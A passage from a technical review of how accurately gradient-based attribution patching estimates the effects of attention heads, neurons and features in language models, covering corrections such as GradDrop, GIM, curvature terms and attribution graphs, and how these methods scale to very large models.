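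A better test is feasible for attention heads because there are far fewer of them than neurons. Patching every head of Pythia-12B on 50 short prompts takes 72,000 forward passes. By using the same prompts and kind of patch at every Pythia size, researchers could compare the error directly and check whether the true effects have the same distribution. The same measurement on Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads, would take about 800,000 passes. That is expensive but possible for a well-funded laboratory, and it would extend the tested range of model sizes more than thirtyfold.

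## What causes the error, and which corrections work?

The main cause of the error depends on what a researcher patches. When they patch queries or keys, the error comes mostly from the softmax in the same head, and recomputing that softmax exactly removes much of the error with little extra computation. When they patch the output of a whole head, the error comes from the layers after it. In attributions to words, layer normalisation and products of two signals seem to cause more error than the softmax does. Each correction targets one suspected cause, so whether it reduces the error is evidence about that cause.

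### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues split the effect of a query or key patch into two stages. They calculate the change in the head's attention weights exactly, and use the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the output. If pₖ is the weight on position k before the patch, p′ₖ the weight after it, and gₖ the slope of the output metric with respect to that weight, the estimate is

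Δ̂ = Σₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ) gₖ

To correct a query, they run the model on both prompts, combine the second prompt's query with the first prompt's keys, and apply the softmax again. Correcting a key is harder because it affects the attention of every later position. The obvious calculation for all keys takes compute that grows with the cube of the text length, but they found a method whose compute grows with the square, as attention's does. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

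In the example head, the top position is 8 ahead in score and adds 3 to the right answer's logit. When a key patch moves the gap to −2, plain attribution patching estimates that the logit will drop by 0.01. If the softmax is recomputed, the attention weight falls by 0.880 and the estimated drop is 2.64, which is exactly right if the rest of the model is linear. This correction removed many of the false negatives among queries and keys in Pythia-12B.

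The correction applies only when a researcher patches a query or key directly. It does not help with patches to a word, an earlier head or the residual stream, because the gradient for those patches still passes through the softmaxes of later heads.

### Effects that cancel

A model component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose an attention head directly adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.8, for a true total effect of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01. An error of about 24% in the indirect effect has made the total 95% too small.

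Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, leaving out the run that blocks the part's own layer. If the model has 32 layers and a single later layer produces the whole response, one run gives 1 and the other 30 give 0.01 each. The average is 0.042, which is still too low but is four times the original estimate and may be enough to put the head on a shortlist.

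The AtP* paper highlights three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop moved sharply up the ranking. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Such high ratios are expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so either two indirect effects cancelled or its error had another cause.

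Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces the error that GradDrop corrects. Kramár and colleagues recommend both GradDrop and the softmax correction for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention parts, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

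Integrated gradients should help wherever the output flattens at one end of a patch. Researchers often apply the method to edges, the connections between parts of the model. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the first part's output by the gradient at the second part's input. The integrated version averages that gradient over several points between the two prompts. To save compute, the integrated version usually changes all parts of the model at once, so an edge's score also reflects changes in the other parts.

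*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined one connection on the name task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. The paper's method chooses a different path. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the altered prompt. On six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, the method's circuits were up to 17.7% more faithful than circuits of the same size from earlier gradient methods.

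Where the output doesn't change along the path, that stretch should add nothing to the estimate, and a straight path with enough points gives the exact effect of patching one part of the model. Five points are too few because some fall on these flat stretches and give no information about how the output changes elsewhere.

EAP-GP makes better use of a small number of points but loses the guarantee of exactness. It multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations, even though its path is not straight. Its steps also have a fixed length, so the path may not end at the altered activation. The improvement in faithfulness suggests that flat gradients harm circuit searches, but it doesn't show which part of the network makes them flat.

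### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues built GIM by changing the backward pass in three places, while the forward pass stays as it is.

The first change addresses attention self-repair, in which one position compensates for another that carries the same information. GIM divides all scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing each softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly, and calculates the gradient from those weights. For the head with scores 8, 8 and 0, lowering the first two scores by 16 reduces the output by 0.999. The ordinary gradient predicts a reduction of 0.003, and the gradient at a temperature of 2 predicts 0.14 (before any constant factor).

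GIM's higher temperature also helps with saturation. When a patch moves the gap between two positions' attention scores from 8 to −2, the predicted change in attention weight rises from 0.0034 to 0.18, while the true change is 0.88. But when a patch moves the gap only from 8 to 6, GIM predicts a change of 0.035, while the true change is 0.002. The higher temperature therefore reduces false negatives but overstates the effect of patches that change little.

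The second change holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant. Edin and colleagues' aim is to remove the self-repair that normalisation causes.

Another, simpler reason is that a straight-line estimate can get the divisor wrong. Suppose a patch turns a vector through a right angle without changing its length, so the true divisor is the same before and after. The length falls at the start of the path between the two vectors, and a straight-line estimate extends that fall until the length reaches zero. Kramár and colleagues note that Nanda had already recommended a fixed divisor for large patches.

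The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero reduces the product by 180. But the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, which gives an estimated reduction of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient corrects the estimate to 180.

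Halving is exact only when the patch removes the input completely. If the altered prompt lowers the input from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, from 180 to 80. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the halved one predicts 60, so halving makes the estimate worse. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a part affects the query much more than the key, or the reverse.

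They removed each change in turn to see which matters most, scoring words in six datasets with five models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged from their results. Higher is better.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.38 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.34 |
| Without fixed normalisation | −0.01 |
| Without halved products | −0.23 |

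Removing the softmax correction usually lowers the score less than removing any other correction. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing it raises the score from 0.41 to about 0.5, although in Qwen2.5 3B the score falls from 0.29 to about 0.13. Without halved products, GIM does no better than gradient times input, which averages −0.22 on the same models.

This is evidence that the softmax is not the main source of error in word attributions. A word also affects the output through the values that heads copy, and the softmax in those heads does not distort that effect. But a temperature of 2 is a mild correction, so the experiment may understate the harm from saturation. Edin and colleagues expect the ablation results to carry over to circuits, but they ran the ablation only on words.

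### Relevance rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a set of rules for dividing the output score among the inputs. It works backwards through the network, and each layer passes on the total it receives. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, gives half the relevance of a product to each factor, as GIM does. For the softmax, it assigns the score zⱼ a relevance of

zⱼ (Rⱼ − pⱼ Σₖ Rₖ)

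where Rₖ is the relevance of attention weight k. In a saturated head, one position has nearly all the weight and usually nearly all the relevance, so the expression in brackets is close to zero. The rule then fails in the same way as the gradient.

AttnLRP is still much better than integrated gradients at identifying which words matter. In Edin and colleagues' results for five Llama and Qwen models, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency averages 0.29 for AttnLRP, 0.33 for GIM and −0.18 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP also halves the gradient at products, so its result is consistent with the ablation. Relevance patching (RelP) uses similar rules to find circuits.

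*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, another name for TransformerLRP. CP-LRP uses no softmax rule. It holds the attention weights constant and passes relevance only through the values. The paper measured how well each method's scores correlated with the change in BERT's prediction when one word at a time was masked. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

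The change helped most in the middle and later layers. On the short sentences, correlation rose steeply once the constant weights reached layer 6 of 12. The softmax rule apparently added more error than information in the middle and later layers. When many words were removed in order of relevance, though, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the short sentences and slightly worse on the long reviews.

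This result doesn't support the idea that sharp attention causes the error. You et al. link the error to flat attention, which they observed in several of the middle and later layers. When many positions have large and similar scores, removing one can change the output in ways that the slope does not predict. They tested only one small model, which, unlike today's language models, lets each word attend to later ones.

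Halving has another weakness, which they illustrate with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. The attribution depends on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't affect the output and removing any one input would reduce the output from 24 to 0. GIM's halved gradients give the same results for this product, so GIM has the same weakness.

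### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the leading error term:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀ(∇²M)δ

The matrix ∇²M, called the Hessian, is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with the patch δ. Taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating again gives this product. For large patches, dividing the path into K steps and making the correction at each reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

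The table gives the relative error on the five heads with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
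| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – | 89.5% |

On names, the five-step correction removes over 80% of the error in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters. It seems to keep working on names as models grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters. On facts, the correction removes little of the error at any size.

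The integrated gradients column gives reason to doubt these factual errors. Zhang and Wang apply the method to one head at a time, so with enough steps it should converge to the true effect. Yet on names in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. An abrupt change between sample points could cause a large error, but adding steps should reduce it.

More likely, the direct patches and the gradients measured slightly different quantities, perhaps because of how Zhang and Wang implemented them. If so, curvature causes only part of the reported error on facts, and a better gradient method could not remove the rest.

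### Local or network-level curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that local fixes such as GIM and Kramár and colleagues' corrections are incomplete, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, they compare the local curvature, f″(z), with the network-level curvature, which is the second derivative of the output metric M with respect to z. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) alone produced errors above 750%.

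These numbers don't isolate the contribution of the activation function. If h = f(z) is the neuron's output, then

d²M/dz² = (dM/dh) f″(z) + (d²M/dh²) f′(z)²

In the error, local curvature is multiplied by dM/dh, the slope of the output metric with respect to the neuron's output. This slope differs in size and sign between neurons. Without it, curvature would correlate poorly with the error and give a useless correction, even if the neuron's activation function caused all of the error.

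Zhang and Wang's other measurements support a local fix for neurons, which is to patch a neuron's output instead of its input. In Pythia-410M, the error is 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs. Only the activation function separates the two, so it must cause most of the error for inputs. The curvature correction reduces that error to 11.7%, so patching the output is still more accurate, and it takes less compute. The same is true in Pythia-2.8B, where the error is 15.6% for inputs after the curvature correction and 6.2% for outputs.

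Their argument holds for head outputs. A head's output enters the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which is linear, so all the curvature comes from later operations. But they measured the error only for head outputs, neurons, the outputs of feed-forward steps, the residual stream, and features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the residual stream. They did not measure it for queries or keys, which Kramár and colleagues' softmax correction is designed for.

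They did apply a version of Kramár and colleagues' corrections to head outputs in Pythia-410M, and the median error fell from 4.4% to 2.9%. According to their description, this version modifies the softmax's backward pass and suppresses gradients from parts whose activations change region. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the softmax in the forward pass and block one layer at a time. Their softmax correction would leave the estimate for a head's output unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about that correction.

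The saturated head shows why queries and keys need to be treated separately. For a patch that moves the gap from 8 to −2, the true change in weight is −0.880. The gradient estimate is −0.0034, and adding the curvature gives −0.020, because the second derivative is also tiny where the head is saturated. Five steps give a close estimate of −0.95, and recomputing the softmax gives the exact change.

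A researcher could combine the two approaches for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax and then adding a curvature correction for everything after the attention weights. Comparing the combined method with each correction alone, on the same queries and keys, would show how much error comes from the softmax and how much from later layers.

### One part or many

GIM does worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 model-task combinations Zhang and Wang tested, but it outperforms other gradient methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Zhang and Wang compare each estimate with the effect of patching one head alone, while MIB changes many parts of the model together.

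MIB uses a method's scores to rank the connections in a model, keeps a fraction of them, and replaces the rest with activations from an altered prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, where 1 is the full model's preference. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this measure against the fraction kept, from 0.1% to 100%.

Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM across models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.56 for the best version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain gradients and 0.27 for a random ranking. The table compares methods on the six settings in which Zhang and Wang also tested their five-step correction. The figures for the other methods come from Edin and colleagues.

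| Model and task | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Curvature, five steps | GIM | Direct patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 | – |
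| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 | – |

The last column shows the scores for patching each connection directly, which gives its true individual effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, direct patching scores well below GIM. On multiple choice, it scores no better than plain gradients. Accurate estimates of individual effects are therefore not enough to find a good circuit. The curvature correction only approximates direct patching but also beats it in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so greater accuracy can't explain that advantage.

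When two positions carry the same information, patching the key at just one of them has no effect, so the right estimate by Zhang and Wang's standard is zero. GIM gives both keys a positive score. This counts as an error in Zhang and Wang's test, but it helps a circuit keep at least one of the keys. Edin and colleagues say the right choice depends on the causal question. They also call their own assumption naive, because it treats all interacting attention scores as if they always changed together.

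The difference between single and joint effects probably doesn't fully explain why GIM does worse. Halving the gradient at every product shrinks many estimates, which raises the relative error even if GIM ranks the heads well. But GIM also ranks heads less well, finding fewer of the most important ones than attribution patching in 17 of 18 comparisons. In Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6% but increased the error on the top five, so its mistakes are mainly on the most important heads.

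CPR is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that it has no upper limit and mostly reflects performance with large circuits. A score above 1 means some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out parts that oppose that answer. On MIB's other measure, which uses each score's size but not its sign, GIM does about as well as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come from separating helpful parts from harmful ones.

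### Costs at 8 billion parameters

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. The table gives the approximate number of passes for one pair of prompts, calculated from the description of each method.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or GIM | 2 | 1 |
| Softmax correction for queries and keys | under 4 | 1 |
| GradDrop | 2 | up to 33 |
| Curvature, one step, all heads together | 2 | 2 |
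| Integrated gradients, ten steps, all heads together | about 10 | 10 |
| Patching each head directly | about 1,024 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps, one head at a time | 10,240 | 10,240 |

Zhang and Wang estimate that running integrated gradients on one head at a time would take about 25 GPU-days per task at this size. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. They describe the correction as the only second-order one that fits a typical research budget.

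For heads, integrated gradients is better compared with direct patching. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so ten steps of integrated gradients take as much compute as about 30 direct patches, and they only approximate what a single patch measures exactly. If the 25-day estimate is right, patching every head would take less than one GPU-day. Zhang and Wang had to patch the heads anyway to measure the errors. Corrections that take little compute matter more for neurons and connections, because there are far more of them than heads. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B has 179,749 connections in MIB.

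The low cost of the curvature correction depends on handling all heads together, and that changes what it measures. If δᵢ is the patch to head i and Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives with respect to heads i and j, one product for all heads gives the correction

½ δᵢᵀ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ

The combined curvature correction includes the interactions of head i with every other head. The correction for head i alone is ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, which requires a separate product for each head and therefore more compute than patching the heads directly. Zhang and Wang's proofs use the separate correction, but the compute they describe is for the combined one. They criticise the low-compute version of integrated gradients for mixing in interactions, and the combined correction has the same problem.

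### Finding the estimates that need correcting

A researcher could save compute by correcting only the unreliable estimates. For this, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate:

R = |δᵀ(∇²M)δ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones were that far off. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of seventh scored 1.32, so it was also flagged. The one-step correction moved that head up to 12th.

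Calculating R requires the curvature term, and with that term the one-step correction takes a single addition. R can therefore save compute only when the next step needs more computation, as five-step correction and direct patching do.

R is also a poor guide to importance for a key in a saturated head, because it is about half the change in the score gap, whatever the true effect. R is 5 for the patch from 8 to −2 and 1 for the harmless patch from 8 to 6. Both values are far above the threshold.

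Kramár and colleagues offer a check that needs no gradients. They set aside the parts with the highest estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each part, they compare the average effect of subsets with and without it. A statistical test gives an upper limit on the largest effect that attribution patching has missed. The check can reveal false negatives from saturation, cancellation or anything else that distorts the gradient. But it assumes that the parts' effects roughly add up, so it is less reliable when parts can replace one another.

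Another approach, Guided-AP, learns the errors from a few direct patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) bases it on three patterns, which it illustrates with GPT-2: a few parts of the model account for most of the error, errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, and each part's error is similar across prompts for the same task. For each prompt, the method directly patches B parts and uses their true effects, then adds a learned correction cᵢ to the estimate for every other part.

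Consistent errors are useful because a false negative on one prompt will probably be a false negative on the next. If researchers directly patch a key with a low estimate on a few prompts and find a large effect, they can correct its estimate on later prompts without knowing whether saturation, normalisation or a later layer caused the error. But the corrections are specific to a task and a model, so researchers need to run new direct patches for each new large model.

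### Learning the ranking

Arora and colleagues train a ranking of parts directly. Their method, MAttr, starts each part's score at zero. At each training step, it picks a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the model, using each part's weight to mix its original activation with its activation from the altered prompt. It uses the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

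MAttr still depends on gradients, but it computes them in many states of the model. Arora and colleagues prove that after one training step the scores are, on average, equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training goes beyond integrated gradients because the model's state depends on the scores learned so far. Some training steps should reveal a backup part that matters only when another part is mostly missing.

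On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, MAttr scores 5.6 and the runner-up scores 1.95. Some of that lead reflects the weaknesses of CPR. Arora and colleagues also measured how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, giving small circuits much more weight. On this measure, MAttr beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component. MAttr also takes longer than a single attribution, using 5,000 training steps per task in their extended version of the benchmark.

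Their comparison of rankings suggests that gradients may go wrong in the feed-forward steps. For whole feed-forward steps, the weaker gradient methods produced rankings that differed from MAttr's, but their rankings of whole heads were similar to MAttr's. Direct patching and AttnLRP produced rankings much closer to MAttr's.

Gradient rankings don't seem to fail at attention heads when each head is treated as a single part, though this comparison would not show errors in a head's queries and keys. A feed-forward step's output is a large part of the residual stream, so these results fit Nanda's observation that straight-line estimates are worst for large patches.

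## Do interpretability methods built on small models carry over to the largest ones?

Researchers have used circuit analysis on a model with 70 billion parameters and gradient-based tracing on Anthropic's Claude models. They then intervened directly in the models and confirmed some of the mechanisms they had found. These checks test selected findings and don't provide an error rate for gradient attribution like those measured in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Anthropic's main tracing method holds attention fixed, which avoids the slope of the softmax but means the method can't show why a head attends where it does.

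### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla 70B

Early circuit studies mostly used models about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla 70B, studying how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion and 1-billion-parameter models scored 26% and 25%, where guessing gives 25%, so nobody could have found the circuit for this skill in them.

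Lieberum and colleagues measured the direct effect of each head and feed-forward step on the logits using one forward pass and no gradients. They could do this because the logits are a sum of contributions from these parts if the final normalisation factor stays fixed. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward steps, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward steps supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When they copied the activations of all 45 parts from a prompt with a different correct answer, the model recovered most of its performance on the new answer.

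Patching the 45 parts one at a time showed that the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspect that backup parts distorted some of their results. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it supplies information to later heads. Filtering by direct effect would exclude such a head before the patching stage if it acted entirely through later heads.

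The most interesting heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer. On ordinary MMLU questions, the researchers could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the model worse. They guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "third item". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so this explanation was partly right. The researchers call their results noisy and sometimes contradictory.

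Nanda, a co-author, wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although the infrastructure was painful and the analysis took months of manual work. He guessed that circuits are messy in models of every size. If so, researchers could study the mess faster in small ones.

That conclusion applies to activation patching and direct effects. Gradient-based attribution patching could miss the queries of the heads that pick the right letter if those heads move nearly all their attention from one letter to another when the answer changes. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this error by patching activations directly, so their success at 70 billion parameters is not evidence that attribution patching would have worked at that scale.

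### Making the model linear

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method that uses gradients. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. Anthropic has not published the parameter count of either.

The first step is to train a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward steps. The transcoder uses units called features, each of which is active on only a few tokens and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can help reproduce the feed-forward outputs at that layer and all later ones.

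For each prompt, they then build a replacement model. They substitute the features for the neurons and hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original run. At every layer and token they add an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, below which the feature outputs zero. The input to feature t is therefore a plain sum over everything that feeds it:

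hₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the slope of hₜ with respect to that activation. If aₛ is 2 and the slope is 1.5, the earlier feature contributes 3 to hₜ. A backward pass computes the slopes, which are accurate because the function is linear. The features and their contributions form an attribution graph, which the researchers usually prune to about a tenth of its nodes.

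The slopes are exact for the replacement model, in which attention is fixed. In the saturated head described earlier, which puts a weight of 0.99966 on one position and adds 3 to a logit, freezing attention gives the information copied from that position a contribution of about 3 and gives the key that attracted the attention zero. An ordinary gradient gives that key almost nothing too. But in a head that splits its attention evenly between two positions with different values, an ordinary gradient would reflect the influence of the keys, while the frozen version still gives them zero. Freezing therefore leaves out the keys' influence in every head, whereas ordinary gradients miss it in saturated ones, though researchers know in advance what freezing omits.

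An attribution graph can leave out the most important part of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Lieberum and colleagues had investigated that part of the computation in Chinchilla. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

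The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer a question. If the model answers because of this suppression, the graph doesn't show the suppressed features unless the researcher adds them by hand. An ordinary gradient can similarly miss the effect of an idle neuron that a patch would switch on.

### Coverage and errors of attribution graphs

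The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models, but the error was still almost twice as high for Haiku, even though its transcoder had three times as many features. This suggests that more capable models are harder to approximate with transcoders, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

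Without the frozen values and error terms, mistakes build up from layer to layer. When the 18-layer model's largest transcoder replaced its feed-forward steps, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so very predictable tokens did not inflate this figure.

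The error terms are unexplained, and they can dominate the graph on unusual inputs. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. This seriously limits the graphs' usefulness for investigating attacks on a model.

To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. When they made the same changes in the replacement and original models, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. They suspect this is because the normalisation step in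 the replacement doesn't respond to the changes. Edin and colleagues' word rankings improved when they held this step fixed, but a ranking doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects.

For individual case studies, researchers usually changed whole groups of related features at once and chose the layer where the change had the greatest effect. This can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the predicted direction, but it is a weak test of how large the effect is. It also rarely reveals false negatives, because researchers mostly test features already highlighted in the graph.

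Anthropic acknowledges that each graph also takes a person hours to read, and that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short, simple prompts. Even so, research groups at several organisations have replicated the method, according to Neuronpedia, which hosts tools for exploring these graphs.

A transcoder may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as features from sparse autoencoders. They use gradients to trace circuits directly through neurons, which avoids the errors a transcoder introduces by imperfectly replacing part of the model. However, the gradients then have to pass through the model's own nonlinear functions. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their transcoder features outperformed individual neurons on every measure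 they used.

### Attributing attention scores to features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of what freezing leaves out. A head's queries and keys are linear in the residual stream once normalisation is fixed. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, the attention score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

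z = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(fᵢ · Wfⱼ)

In this formula, i runs over the features at the current position, j runs over those at the position being scored, a is a feature's activation, f is its direction, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The full sum also includes bias terms and whatever the features don't capture. This calculation needs no gradient and stops before the softmax, so saturation can't distort it.

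But because the method stops at the score, a feature pair's contribution doesn't show how much the pair affects the attention weight. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the score of the top position, and there is only one other position. If the top score is then 8 higher than the other, removing the pair lowers the top position's attention weight by 0.002. If it is 1 higher, removing the pair lowers the weight by 0.46. The pair's attribution is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain the competition between positions, although researchers can inspect the other positions' scores by hand.

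They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku to revisit the examples where attribution graphs had failed. In the multiple-choice question, certain heads attended to B because a "correct answer" feature was active on that option. The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the feature there and injecting it into a wrong option, and the results supported it. In another example, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

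The Aunt Sally example is also evidence of redundancy in a production model. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many. They think later heads had been compensating, as in the smaller models where other researchers measured self-repair. Testing one head at a time, with either gradients or patches, could therefore miss important heads in Haiku.

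The new graphs are less exact than those from the earlier method. To find out which head carries each connection, Kamath and colleagues use residual-stream features at every layer and compute gradients between neighbouring layers. These gradients pass through the original feed-forward steps, so the attributions are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

Tassis and Crovella (2026) use a different method, ACC++, to look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. ACC++ extracts a circuit from a single forward pass, without a replacement model or patching, so it doesn't depend on the slope of the softmax.

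### Anthropic's reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of first derivatives, so this is a gradient method. It estimates which concepts an internal activation makes the model likely to put into words later, by averaging the activation's effect on later outputs over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

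Averaging gradients over many contexts could reduce the harm from saturation. Suppose the gap between the two attention scores in a two-position head is 8 in nine contexts out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The slope of the attention weight is 0.000335 in the nine and 0.25 in the tenth, so the average is 0.025, about 75 times the slope in a typical context. A connection whose gradient is near zero on one prompt would still show up in the average. But the average describes an activation's usual effect, which may be wrong for the prompt a researcher wants to explain.

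In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers prevented Claude from using the representations that the lens identifies. Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This is good evidence that the representations matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't measure how accurately the lens estimates the effect of each one or how many important representations it misses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

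Other Anthropic work from that year relies less on attributing outputs to parts of the model. An April paper on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed in RSS Parrot's automated copy of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, includes tests showing that the model's representations of these concepts influence its outputs. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether amplifying the feature will change the model's behaviour. If this result holds up, researchers could use the connections to choose which features to test.

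### Recovering hidden rules

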